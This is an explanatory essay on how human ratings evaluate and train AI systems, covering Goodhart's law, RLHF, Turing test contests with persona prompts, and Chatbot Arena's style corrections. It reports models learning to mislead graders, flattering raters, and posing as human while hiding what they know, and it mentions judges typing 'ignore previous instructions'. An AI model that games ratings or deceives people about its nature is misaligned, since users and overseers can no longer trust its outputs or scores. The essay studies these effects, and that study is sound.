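# Human-rated tests of AI systems, and what happens when the raters' reactions become the target

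## Reactions and quality: how ratings are used to revise AI systems

A human-rated test scores an AI system by people's reactions to it. A contest judge may guess whether the hidden partner in a typed conversation is a person or a program. A website visitor may vote for the better of two answers. A chatbot's users may press a thumbs-up button or come back the next day. Alan Turing proposed a test of this sort in 1950. Companies that build large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) now use such scores to compare and improve their models.

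To improve a system using ratings, a developer repeatedly changes it, collects people's reactions and keeps whatever they liked better. After many rounds, the system fits the raters' preferences. It may or may not have become better at its task, and finding out requires a different kind of measurement.

### One answer, two scores

A *rater* is anyone whose reaction counts towards a score, whether a paid grader, a volunteer voter, a contest judge or an ordinary user. A *reaction measure* is a score based on what raters feel or do when they see an output, such as a vote, a thumbs-up, a return visit or a changed opinion. A *quality measure* is a score that does not depend on the rater's impression, such as one based on correct answers, passed tests or checked facts.

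Reaction measures and quality measures can disagree about the same piece of work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave students with programming experience ten minutes to decide whether a program from a language model solved a set problem. The students could run the program and write their own tests. One program passed every test its grader wrote, and the grader accepted it (a reaction measure). But it passed only 26.8% of the much more thorough tests in the benchmark that the problem came from (a quality measure). A second program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests. It was also wrong, but its code was tidy enough for a grader to find the mistake easily.

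In that experiment, a program counts as correct only if it passes all the benchmark's tests, so accepting the first program was a false positive. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct.

A quality measure can also depend on human judgment. In the same experiment, three to five people with no time limit had settled the right answers to the reading questions. They based those answers on the passage, so the answers stay the same however eloquently a model defends a wrong option.

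### Why developers ask people at all

Many tasks, such as writing a cover letter or giving advice about a quarrel with a landlord, have no answer key. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is severely critical of the best-known voting site, but it acknowledges that multiple-choice exams stopped reflecting the open-ended ways people use these models, and that a site where anyone can ask a new question every day can keep up with those uses. Careful experts with unlimited time could judge most answers well, but as Wen and colleagues note, such judgements are too expensive for large-scale training or testing, so developers rely on quick ones instead.

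Ordinary raters' judgments are also useful. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported on more than 240,000 votes from the public and found that they agreed well with expert raters.

For some products, being liked is part of the goal. If a user prefers one wedding toast to another, the preferred toast is the better one for that user. This makes it hard to say in general what counts as a flaw in a rating. *Appeal* means whatever in an output raises ratings without raising quality, such as length, formatting, warmth or confidence. Warmth is part of the quality of a condolence letter, but it is appeal in an answer that gives the wrong dosage. *Sycophancy* is a form of appeal that involves agreeing with, flattering or validating a user beyond what the facts support.

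### Votes, points and A/B tests

The simplest way to collect reactions is to show people two answers and ask which is better, since they find comparing answers easier than giving a mark out of ten. Chatbot Arena, a public website that the research organisation LMSYS opened in 2023, works this way. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models, which the platform chooses and keeps anonymous. The visitor can send as many further messages as they like before voting for either model, declaring a draw or rejecting both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that this prevents a model's reputation from influencing the vote.

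Turning votes into a ranking takes some statistics. A plain win rate would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives every competitor a strength and ties the strengths to the chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Here a and b are the strengths of A and B, and only the difference between them matters. A computer searches for the strengths under which the recorded votes are most probable, and those are the *Bradley-Terry scores*. Chatbot Arena stretches them to the range familiar from Elo ratings in chess. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces code from the site with the customary constant of 400, which gives

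P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is A's lead in points. A lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of the time, 100 points about 64%, and 400 points about 91%. So a model 50 points ahead still loses roughly three votes in seven.

Elo's own method adjusts ratings after each game, so recent games weigh more. This suits chess players, whose form changes, better than it suits a fixed model. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Bradley-Terry fit instead weighs all votes equally, regardless of when they were cast. Singh and colleagues list three conditions for the fit: the matches must be a fair sample, every model must connect to every other through some chain of matches, and strength must be transitive, so that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A also tends to beat C. A single number per model can't show that one model is better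 than another at code but worse at poetry.

Chance also affects the scores. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model on Chatbot Arena, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points.

A company with millions of users can measure their reactions without asking them anything. In an *A/B test*, it gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares how many in each group press thumbs-up, how long they stay, and how many return within the week. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the versions. With 100,000 users in each group, luck typically moves the gap between two rates near 50% by only about 0.2 percentage points, so an A/B test can detect a very slight preference. The result doesn't show why users had that preference, since a person may return to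 a chatbot because its last answer was right or because it was flattering.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers can also use ratings to change a model directly. The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses with high predicted human ratings.

A developer first collects many pairs of answers to the same prompts, and raters mark the one they prefer in each pair. Next the developer fits a *reward model*, usually itself a language model, altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The developer adjusts the reward model until those numbers, used as strengths in the Bradley-Terry formula, predict the raters' choices as well as possible. During optimisation, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model's weights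 (the numbers inside it that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This repeats many times with no person involved. Developers use a reward model because paying raters to judge every trial answer would cost too much. They often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

*Best-of-n* sampling is a less expensive alternative that does not change the model's weights. The model writes n answers to a prompt, and the user sees only the one that the reward model scores highest. Developers can also use an *automatic judge*, a language model that rates or compares outputs in place of a person.

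Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities in this process: whether an answer is correct, how people rate it, and the score that training increases. These can diverge. People approve of wrong answers that are assertive, flattering or long, and a reward model fitted to their approval reproduces this bias and adds errors of its own. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found a regular relationship that describes how far a developer can raise the reward model's score before the true score starts to fall.

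### What repeated testing changes

Developers can use raters' scores to select a version of a system or to train one. *Selecting on reactions* means testing several versions made during a model's development, called *variants*, and keeping the one raters like best. The ratings don't change the variants, so the winner can be no more ingratiating than the most ingratiating variant tested. *Training on reactions* means changing a model's weights so that it produces more of what raters liked, as RLHF does. Training has no such limit, because each small change builds on the last and can lead to answers unlike any the raters saw. Gao and colleagues observed this contrast on a small scale, with best-of-n staying close to the starting model even for large n while reinforcement learning kept moving away from it.

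Repeated testing can also lead the organisers to revise the test itself. LMSYS's December update, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), reports that the organisers replaced Elo's running updates with the Bradley-Terry fit, which gave steadier ratings and proper confidence intervals. They later added style control, which estimates models' scores while holding features such as length and formatting equal. A test can also change without anyone editing it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that the people who rate these models have raised their standards.

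A rise in a score can therefore come from a better model, a more pleasing one, a luckier one or a different test.

### Goodhart's law

The general worry is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Around 1970 Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, found that the amount of money people in Britain wanted to hold followed incomes and interest rates quite steadily. The Bank used this result to argue that it could control money through interest rates instead of direct limits on bank lending, and it dropped those limits in 1971. Within two years bank lending and the broad money supply had grown far faster than the old relation predicted. In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart attributes much of this to the new regime itself, which had set the banks competing for deposits. He was intrigued that in most developed countries the relation that failed worst was the one for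 whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen as its guide.

Charles Goodhart wrote what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, saying that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The best-known version is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes both versions. Strathern's is broader because it isn't limited to statistical regularities or government policy.

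Neither wording explains why a measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, all of which have counterparts in ratings. First, choosing the highest score also selects for luck and anything else besides quality that raises the score. Second, optimizing hard for a score can lead a system to behave in ways for which nobody has checked that the score still tracks the goal. Third, a developer may act on something that merely accompanied quality. Thorough answers tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer does not make it thorough. Fourth, someone with other aims, such as a company that wants a high place on a leaderboard, may deliberately try to raise the score.

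### An illustration with twenty variants

A small invented example shows how much of a higher rating can be real. Suppose a developer has 20 variants of a model, and that each variant's rating is a sum:

rating = quality + appeal + noise

Noise is the chance variation in which voters took part and which prompts they used. In this example, the three parts of the rating vary independently from variant to variant, each following a normal distribution with mean zero. Their variances are 1, 1 and 2, so the rating has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The developer keeps the variant with the highest rating.

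The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's rating should be about 3.7 points above an average variant's. Gao and colleagues show that, for normal variables, each part contributes to such a gain in proportion to its variance. Quality has a quarter of the variance, so it accounts for about 0.93 points of the gain. Appeal accounts for another 0.93, and noise for 1.87.

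Half of the winner's apparent improvement is luck. If new voters rate it, their noise averages zero, so its expected lead drops from 3.7 points to about 1.9. The remaining lead is half quality and half appeal, and more votes can't separate the two. If the developer collects enough votes to remove the noise before choosing, the chosen variant has 1.32 points more quality than average instead of 0.93, but its appeal rises by the same amount. Separating quality from appeal requires a measure of quality, or at least a correction for known sources of appeal.

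In this example, ratings and quality have a correlation of 0.5. This is a reasonable figure, since Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between graders' verdicts on programs and the programs' actual correctness. Their figure is for single programs, though, and an average over many votes would correlate more strongly with quality.

Quality and appeal can be correlated. The correlation may be positive, if a clear explanation is both more accurate and more pleasant to read, or negative, if the more pleasing answer leaves out an awkward qualification. The table gives the winner's expected lead over an average variant in several such cases.

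| Case | Rating | Quality | Appeal | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and appeal independent | 3.73 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.87 |
| Independent, noise removed before choosing | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 0 |
| Correlation +0.5 | 4.18 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| Correlation −0.5 | 3.23 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 2.16 |
| Correlation −0.75, variance of appeal raised to 4 | 3.73 | −0.47 | 2.33 | 1.87 |

Ratings are a better guide to quality when quality and appeal are positively correlated than when they are negatively correlated. If the two vary equally, a negative correlation can eliminate the gain in quality but cannot turn it into a loss. In the last row, variants differ more in appeal than in quality, and quality falls even though the rating rises by exactly as much as in the first row.

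*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives the general formula. If the goal has variance a, everything else in the score has variance b, and their covariance is c, then the goal's share of a high score is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). The paper concludes that a negative covariance helps the goal, because it assumes that the goal varies more than the rest of the score. The table shows the opposite because here the goal has variance 1 and the rest has variance 3, which reverses the effect of c on the share.

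One round of selection has only a small effect. Suppose the developer builds 20 new variants around the winner, with the same spread as before, and does this ten times. Quality and appeal each end up about 9.3 points higher, because their gains accumulate. Luck doesn't accumulate, since it is random in each round. In practice, the spread is unlikely to stay the same. If ways of making the model more accurate run out sooner than ways of making it more agreeable, the new variants will differ less and less in quality. Once the variance of quality has shrunk to a quarter, each round adds four times as much appeal as quality.

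Assuming that errors are normally distributed is also optimistic, because it makes extreme errors very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that with normal errors, the connection between a score and the goal weakens only very slowly as selection gets stricter. If errors follow a power law, where a few are enormous, the top scores can go mainly to the options with the largest errors, and among those options a higher score can even go with a worse result. They suggest that with such errors, a score that has a 0.9 correlation with the goal can safely be used to select only about the top half of the options, and one with a 0.99 correlation only the top 14%. Keeping the best of 20 means selecting the top 5%, which is stricter than either limit.

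## Turing test contests: programs built to be judged human

The oldest human-rated test is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden partners, a person and a machine. Each tries to convince the judge that it is the human. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell which is which.

Turing wanted to discuss whether machines can think without first defining thinking. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber explains the reasoning in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). In practice, people can judge intelligence only by behaviour, and nobody disputes that humans show theirs in conversation, so a machine whose conversation passes for a human's should count as intelligent too. A machine that fails might still be intelligent in a way unlike humans, so passing is a sufficient condition for intelligence but not a necessary one. The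 argument works only if the judge can raise any subject, and Turing chose typed questions and answers because they suit almost any field of human activity.

Turing also predicted that by 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that the imitation game was only an illustration within a larger argument, and that it was not widely seen as a practical contest until the early 1990s.

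### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, established the first such contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. The organisers used a newspaper advertisement to recruit ten judges with no special expertise in computing. Each judge talked for about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people. The organisers believed no program could pass as human in an open conversation, so they limited each conversation to a single topic and banned "trickery or guile". The judges ranked their conversation partners from least to most human and marked where they thought the humans began.

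Joseph Weintraub's program won the contest, and five of the ten judges rated it as human. It used much the same methods as ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot by Joseph Weizenbaum that picks out keywords and turns the user's sentences into questions. Programs like this often produce nonsense, but nonsense suited Weintraub's chosen topic, "whimsical conversation".

Shieber, who was a referee that day, called this strategy "PARRY's finesse", after Kenneth Colby's program that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who compared PARRY's transcripts with those of real patients did no better than chance at picking out the program, but sceptics pointed out that real paranoid patients often give unresponsive answers. Three of the judges in Boston classified Cynthia Clay, a human who answered questions about Shakespeare, as a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know so much about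 him.

Shieber's main objection was that an annual prize encourages tricks over basic research. He imagines a prize for human-powered flight in 1492, which the judges must award every year. A clever entrant wins the first round with big springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the wing, so everyone else builds bigger springs. The research that will one day lead to flight, such as the study of birds and anatomy, doesn't help anyone get higher off the ground. In 1992 Weintraub won again with the same strategy and a new topic, "men vs. women". Shieber concluded that the contest rewarded tricks such as parrying questions and inserting random typing errors. Typing errors can make a program more appealing to judges without improving its ability to converse.

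Loebner answered in *Why a Loebner Prize* that his main purpose had been to develop the test itself, which people had discussed for decades without running it. That is a fair point, and later experimenters did learn to run it better, but entrants kept studying how to handle judges. Starting in 1995, Robby Garner put parts of his program Albert One online to find out what people say to a chatbot, and it won the contest in 1998 and 1999. Jason Hutchens, who programmed the 1996 winner, wrote an article called "How to pass the Turing test by cheating". According to a University of St Andrews lecture slide, *The problem with the Loebner Prize*, Hutchens thought the game was an inadequate test of intelligence because fooling people can be very easy. The contest ended in 2020 without awarding its grand prize.

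### Eugene Goostman

In 2001 three programmers in Saint Petersburg, Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen, developed a chatbot called Eugene Goostman. It plays a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy whose age excuses his ignorance and whose poor English excuses bad grammar and replies that miss the point. One of the 1991 programs had already played a seven-year-old and convinced one judge.

Goostman came second in the Loebner Prize in 2005 and 2008. It convinced 29% of the judges that it was human at a contest in 2012 and 33% at another on 7 June 2014. Turing's prediction implies that at least 30% of judges would be wrong, and Kevin Warwick, who organised the 2014 contest, declared that Goostman had passed.

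The persona works by changing what the judge expects of a human. A judge who would never accept the program's answers from an adult may accept the same answers from a child with little English. The pass mark was also low. In later experiments with five-minute conversations, ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, convinced 22% of judges. The judges and formats differed, but a score of 33% is not very far above that.

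### How Jones and Bergen chose their persona

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, both then cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run the most careful modern versions of the Turing test. They published their prompts and scores, so readers can follow the process of fitting a program to its judges from the start.

The first round, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), ran on a public website. Visitors chatted for up to five minutes with one hidden partner and then decided whether it was a human or an AI. Jones and Bergen tried 45 combinations of a language model, a prompt and a randomness setting. The website showed a combination more often if it had been doing well, so in effect it automatically selected combinations by visitors' reactions. Jones and Bergen also released new versions in batches during the experiment.

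After exclusions, 4,730 games remained. With its worst prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4 convinced 6% of judges that it was human, though that prompt was used in only 18 games. With its best prompt, it convinced 49.7% in 855 games. Human partners convinced 66%. ELIZA convinced 22%, more than any version of the older GPT-3.5.

The winning prompt was a *persona prompt*, an instruction to play a particular character. The character was young, a bit sassy and bad at maths, and didn't know much. GPT-4 was instructed to type in lower case, misspell words and use as few words as possible. Jones and Bergen also compared three pairs of prompts that differed only in how many spelling and grammar mistakes they called for. In each pair, the prompt that called for more mistakes got the model judged human more often, in one case 50% of the time against 35%, although some of the samples were small.

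For the second round, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) revised the winning prompt after studying the first round's transcripts and verdicts. They recruited 500 new participants through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies, and each played once. GPT-4 convinced 54% of its judges that it was human, compared with 50% for GPT-3.5, 22% for ELIZA and 67% for real people. The winning prompt's score did not drop with new judges, so luck explained little of its first-round score.

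Jones and Bergen called GPT-4's 54% score a pass because it is statistically indistinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. But judges called real people human significantly more often than they called GPT-4 human, so as a group they could tell the two apart to some extent. When judges talk to one partner at a time, the score also depends on how trusting they are, since a judge who believes everyone is human will pass any machine.

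### The three-party experiments

The third study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first version circulated in 2025), returned to Turing's design, in which the judge talks with two partners at once. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human partner. The judge saw both conversations side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which partner was human. The median game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

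The new persona was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. In a preliminary study, Jones and Bergen had picked it from five prompts and had picked the two best of seven models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They also tested both models with a shorter prompt that left out the persona but still included the rules, recent news, and the information that the model was in a Turing test and had to seem human. The table gives the share of games in which the judge chose the machine as the human.

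| Machine | Prolific | Students | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 75.5% | 69.2% | 72.8% (185 of 254) |
| Llama with persona | 64.7% | 45.4% | 56.3% (139 of 247) |
| Llama without persona | 47.1% | 26.4% | 38.2% (47 of 123) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42.1% | 27.7% | 35.5% (50 of 141) |
| ELIZA | 27.4% | 18.3% | 23.3% (31 of 133) |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25.4% | 16.7% | 21.6% (27 of 125) |

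Judges who can't tell the machine from the person would pick the machine as the human about 50% of the time. When GPT-4.5 was given a persona, judges picked it over the real human nearly three times out of four.

The persona, a few paragraphs of instructions, added 37 percentage points to GPT-4.5's score and 18 to Llama's, with the models' weights unchanged. Allowing for chance, the plausible range is 28 to 47 points for GPT-4.5 and 7 to 29 for Llama. The persona accounts for about half of GPT-4.5's 73% and a third of Llama's 56%. It also accounts for three quarters of GPT-4.5's lead over ELIZA, whose 23% is a more sensible baseline than zero. On the Elo scale, the persona moved GPT-4.5 from about 104 points behind its human rivals to 171 points ahead.

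Without the persona, neither model was judged human significantly less than 50% of the time by the Prolific judges, but the students could usually tell both models from humans. The students may have benefited from knowing the same campus and slang as their human partners.

Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Of the reasons they gave for their verdicts, 27% concerned linguistic style, such as a typo, and 23% concerned how the conversation flowed. Many judges relied on a gut feeling. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. People voting for the better chatbot, by contrast, tend to like warmth, so what appeals to raters depends on the question they are answering.

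A machine can beat people at seeming human because, as Jones and Bergen explain, the test measures how well each partner fits the judge's idea of a human, or departs from the judge's idea of an AI. The comparison also somewhat favored the machine, because its designers had picked its instructions for their effect on judges, while the human partners had no coaching. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

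### Is convincing people a skill?

Jones and Bergen defend the result by arguing that every AI system needs some kind of instructions and that style alone can't produce a win. To score above 50% in the three-party game, a machine has to seem more human than most of the people it is compared with. The scores partly support this. GPT-4.5 and Llama did about equally well without the persona but were 16 points apart with it, so GPT-4.5 was evidently better at playing the part. In 2023, GPT-3.5 scored only 14% with the winning prompt, in 28 games, while GPT-4 scored 50%.

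Some of the skill in seeming human comes from the people who wrote the prompt. In a UC San Diego news release, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so. But training can replace the prompt. *HAL* (2026) describes a method that finds traits that distinguish human from AI speakers in dialogues such as Turing tests, combines them into a score and uses that score as a training reward. People judged the resulting models to be human more often, and the models' results on other benchmarks stayed about the same.

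So the defence holds if the question is whether a machine can pass for a person, which matters a great deal for fraud, but it doesn't show that passing is evidence of intelligence. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the test discourages a machine from seeming too clever, and the 2023 and 2024 prompts told the model to hide what it knew. If quality means thinking, as Turing intended, nearly all of the persona's effect is on how much the model appeals to judges.

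The judges' verdict is an incomplete measure even of imitation. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reused 557 pairs of conversations from the three-party study. Human judges had correctly told the human from the machine 69% of the time when the machine had no persona and 40% when it had one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reading the transcripts as an automatic judge, fell from 96% to 59%. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical signs of machine-written text, did about as well with the persona as without it, and was right 89% of the time overall when it read only the hidden partners' messages. The persona had changed the impression the machine made without removing those signs. However, GPTZero is not a general test of whether a partner is human. It was right only 59% of the time against ELIZA, which writes nothing like a language model.

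### Experienced judges and stricter tests

A second defence is that judges can learn. In the 2023 round, they became more accurate as they played more games, and people who said they knew more about language models did better. One of the weaker GPT-4 prompts convinced 43% of people in their first game but, by subtraction, about 28% in later games. The winning prompt's rate fell less, from 51% to roughly 43%. Some of the improvement may be because people who played more games were better judges to begin with.

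Knowledge of language models made no difference to judges' accuracy in 2024 and had no consistent effect in the three-party study. Judges in the three-party study got no feedback between rounds, and the number of games they had played affected accuracy among the Prolific participants but not among the students. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told the partner to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

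There is little evidence on how well experts do as judges. Shieber reports that computer experts could easily spot the programs in 1991. Weintraub said he would have exposed his own program by typing gibberish to see if the program repeated it, but the rules forbade that. The psychiatrists who judged PARRY were also experts, but their expertise was in patients. Jones and Bergen have not yet recruited AI specialists as judges, but list this as future work.

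Machines have sometimes done badly in stricter tests. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin and colleagues followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could and tested GPT-4 Turbo in games with no time limit. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) reports that judges identified the machine 97% of the time and attributes this to longer conversations. It also cites a series of ten games in which judges identified ChatGPT-4 nine times.

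Time alone is unlikely to explain the different results. Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with 205 new participants and a fixed 15 minutes per game, and the median conversation grew to 22 messages. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they gave the same persona to GPT-5. Judges chose GPT-5 over the human in 59% of games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The two sets of experiments differed in their models, prompts and time limits, and nobody can yet say which of these was responsible.

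Other researchers have changed the language or the medium. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finland, where the researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. With so few games, even judges who could spot the machine two times in three might have got this result by chance.

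Speech is harder for machines to imitate than text, and lower-case letters and spelling mistakes can't make it seem more human. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who listened to recorded dialogues correctly identified 84% of those between a human and a machine.

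## Chatbot Arena: what voters reward and how the score is corrected

Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for the better of two answers, rather than deciding which partner is human as judges in a Turing test do. These votes produce the best-known public ranking of language models. The site was later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. Its organisers have revised the score many times, often to stop it from rewarding things they don't want to reward.

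### From a prompt to a score

Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, at least one of the two models that answer a visitor's prompt must be public, and at least 20% of battles (Arena's term for these comparisons) are between two public models. In the other battles, one model can be an unreleased model that a company is testing under an anonymous label.

Arena filters out some votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. When many people send the same prompt, Arena keeps only a limited number of the votes, which removes about 10% of the total. It also drops conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering (less than 4%) and, since September 2025, votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically odd.

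The remaining votes go into the Bradley-Terry fit. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to pairings that occur often, so that models with a long history don't dominate the result. A new model needs at least 1,000 votes before its score appears. Against evenly matched opponents, the margin of error is roughly ±20 points after 1,000 votes and about ±10 after 5,000.

The score also depends on what people ask. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 by topic. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI, far more than you would expect from the general public. Visitors asked 205 times how many r's are in "strawberry". More than 1,000 prompts were just greetings such as "hi there", and visitors picked a winner 79% of the time even though the two replies were often almost identical. If those choices were random, they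 favour no model, but they pull every win rate towards 50% and make real differences look smaller. If they weren't random, they rewarded models for giving a friendlier greeting.

### Holding style equal

By the summer of 2024, some of the rankings looked wrong to people who used the models. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, was doing surprisingly well, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their users expected. On 28 August, LMSYS (2024) published a second ranking that controlled for style, measured by the length of an answer and the number of headings, bold passages and list items in it.

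To produce it, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley-Terry regression. Besides the strengths of the two models, the extended regression uses the differences in style between their answers:

log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄

As before, a and b are the models' strengths. Each z is a difference in one style feature, and its coefficient g measures how much voters favour that feature. The fit estimates the strengths and coefficients together, and the strengths become the style-controlled scores.

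For length, Li and colleagues divide the difference by the sum:

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

This makes the difference proportional. Twenty extra tokens (words or pieces of words) give a z of only 0.02 when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 20 and 40.

The regression can separate a model's strength from the effect of its style because the same models meet many times and their answers vary in length. If a model does better in battles where its answer is longer, the regression attributes the difference to length. It then subtracts that effect from the score of every model that usually writes long answers.

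After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose. On a separate list for hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with the latest ChatGPT model, and Llama rose to third. Length accounted for most of these changes, and formatting mattered much less.

### Tone and emoji

Newer models were also becoming more effusive. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) added the number of emoji and the tone of each answer to the list of features. One of Google's Gemini models classified the tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, based on the chatbot's manner, not on how cheerful the subject was. The table gives the coefficients from two versions of the regression, the second without length and formatting.

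| Feature | All features | Emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | |
| Headings | 0.029 | |
| Lists | 0.020 | |
| Bold text | 0.014 | |
| Emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |

The length coefficient of 0.238 is the change in the log-odds of winning for one unit of the feature, not a 24% increase in how often longer answers win, so its meaning depends on the unit. Li and colleagues say that the features have to be normalised before their coefficients can be compared. If that means dividing each feature by its standard deviation, as is usual, then an answer whose length advantage is one standard deviation wins an otherwise even match 56% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of about 41 points on Arena's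 scale. If the coefficient applied directly to the ratio z, an answer twice as long as its rival would win only 52% of the time. On either reading, length matters far more than anything else in the table, and emoji have no effect once tone is held equal.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. This raw win rate suggests a far bigger effect than the coefficients for tone do, but it doesn't account for recent models being both more expressive and better, or for cheerful answers possibly being longer. The coefficients for tone shrink when the regression includes length and formatting, so part of voters' apparent preference for cheerful answers is a preference for long, formatted ones.

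Voters sometimes prefer very negative answers, which beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this is because some users ask to be insulted ("Roast me") and vote for the model that does it properly.

After the scores were corrected for tone, emoji and style, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, which writes more plainly, rose.

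### What the correction can get wrong

Both analyses are observational, as their authors admit. Nobody gave voters the same answer in a long and a short version. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that reasons step by step, which makes its answer both longer and more likely to be right. A voter who prefers that answer is rewarding quality, but the regression counts that as a preference for length.

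Style control can remove much of a model's lead. Suppose a model leads its rival by 60 points and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer. Style control attributes 41 of those points to length, which leaves a lead of 19. The correction is right if the extra text is padding. But if that text is the reasoning that makes the answers correct, the model loses 41 points it deserved, and the votes look the same either way.

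The correction can also be too small, since it only covers features that someone thought to count. An answer that states a wrong date with complete confidence may be shorter and plainer than one that admits some doubt. Style control would not correct for that confidence, and might even raise the wrong answer's score.

Li and colleagues planned randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting directly. A trial that showed voters padded and unpadded versions of the same answer would show how much of the length coefficient comes from voters preferring longer answers for their length alone.

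### The controls in use today

Style control started as an option and now appears to be the default for ordinary chat. The evidence is Arena's August 2025 announcement that it would make an exception for models that search the web, returning their ranking to "ordinary Bradley-Terry" because style had different effects there. Chen and colleagues said in April 2025 that they would soon add sentiment control to every category of the leaderboard, but the changelog contains no sign that tone became part of the default score.

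Arena has since used the same technique to correct for other biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its one-to-one chats into battles partway through the conversation, and in May it started counting the resulting votes. In these battles, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a feature for each bias to the regression for its text, vision, search and document rankings. Neither bias has anything to do with how good an answer is, so correcting for them doesn't raise the doubts that correcting for length does.

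### Citations that support nothing

Citations are useful for testing whether voters reward the appearance of quality. They make an answer look well researched, and anyone can open the link to check whether the source supports the claim.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this on a version of the site for chatbots that search the web. Between March and May 2025 they collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes from users in 136 countries. Voters tended to prefer answers with more citations (coefficient 0.209). For about 800 of these conversations, they used language models to split each answer into claims, fetch the cited pages and label each page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it.

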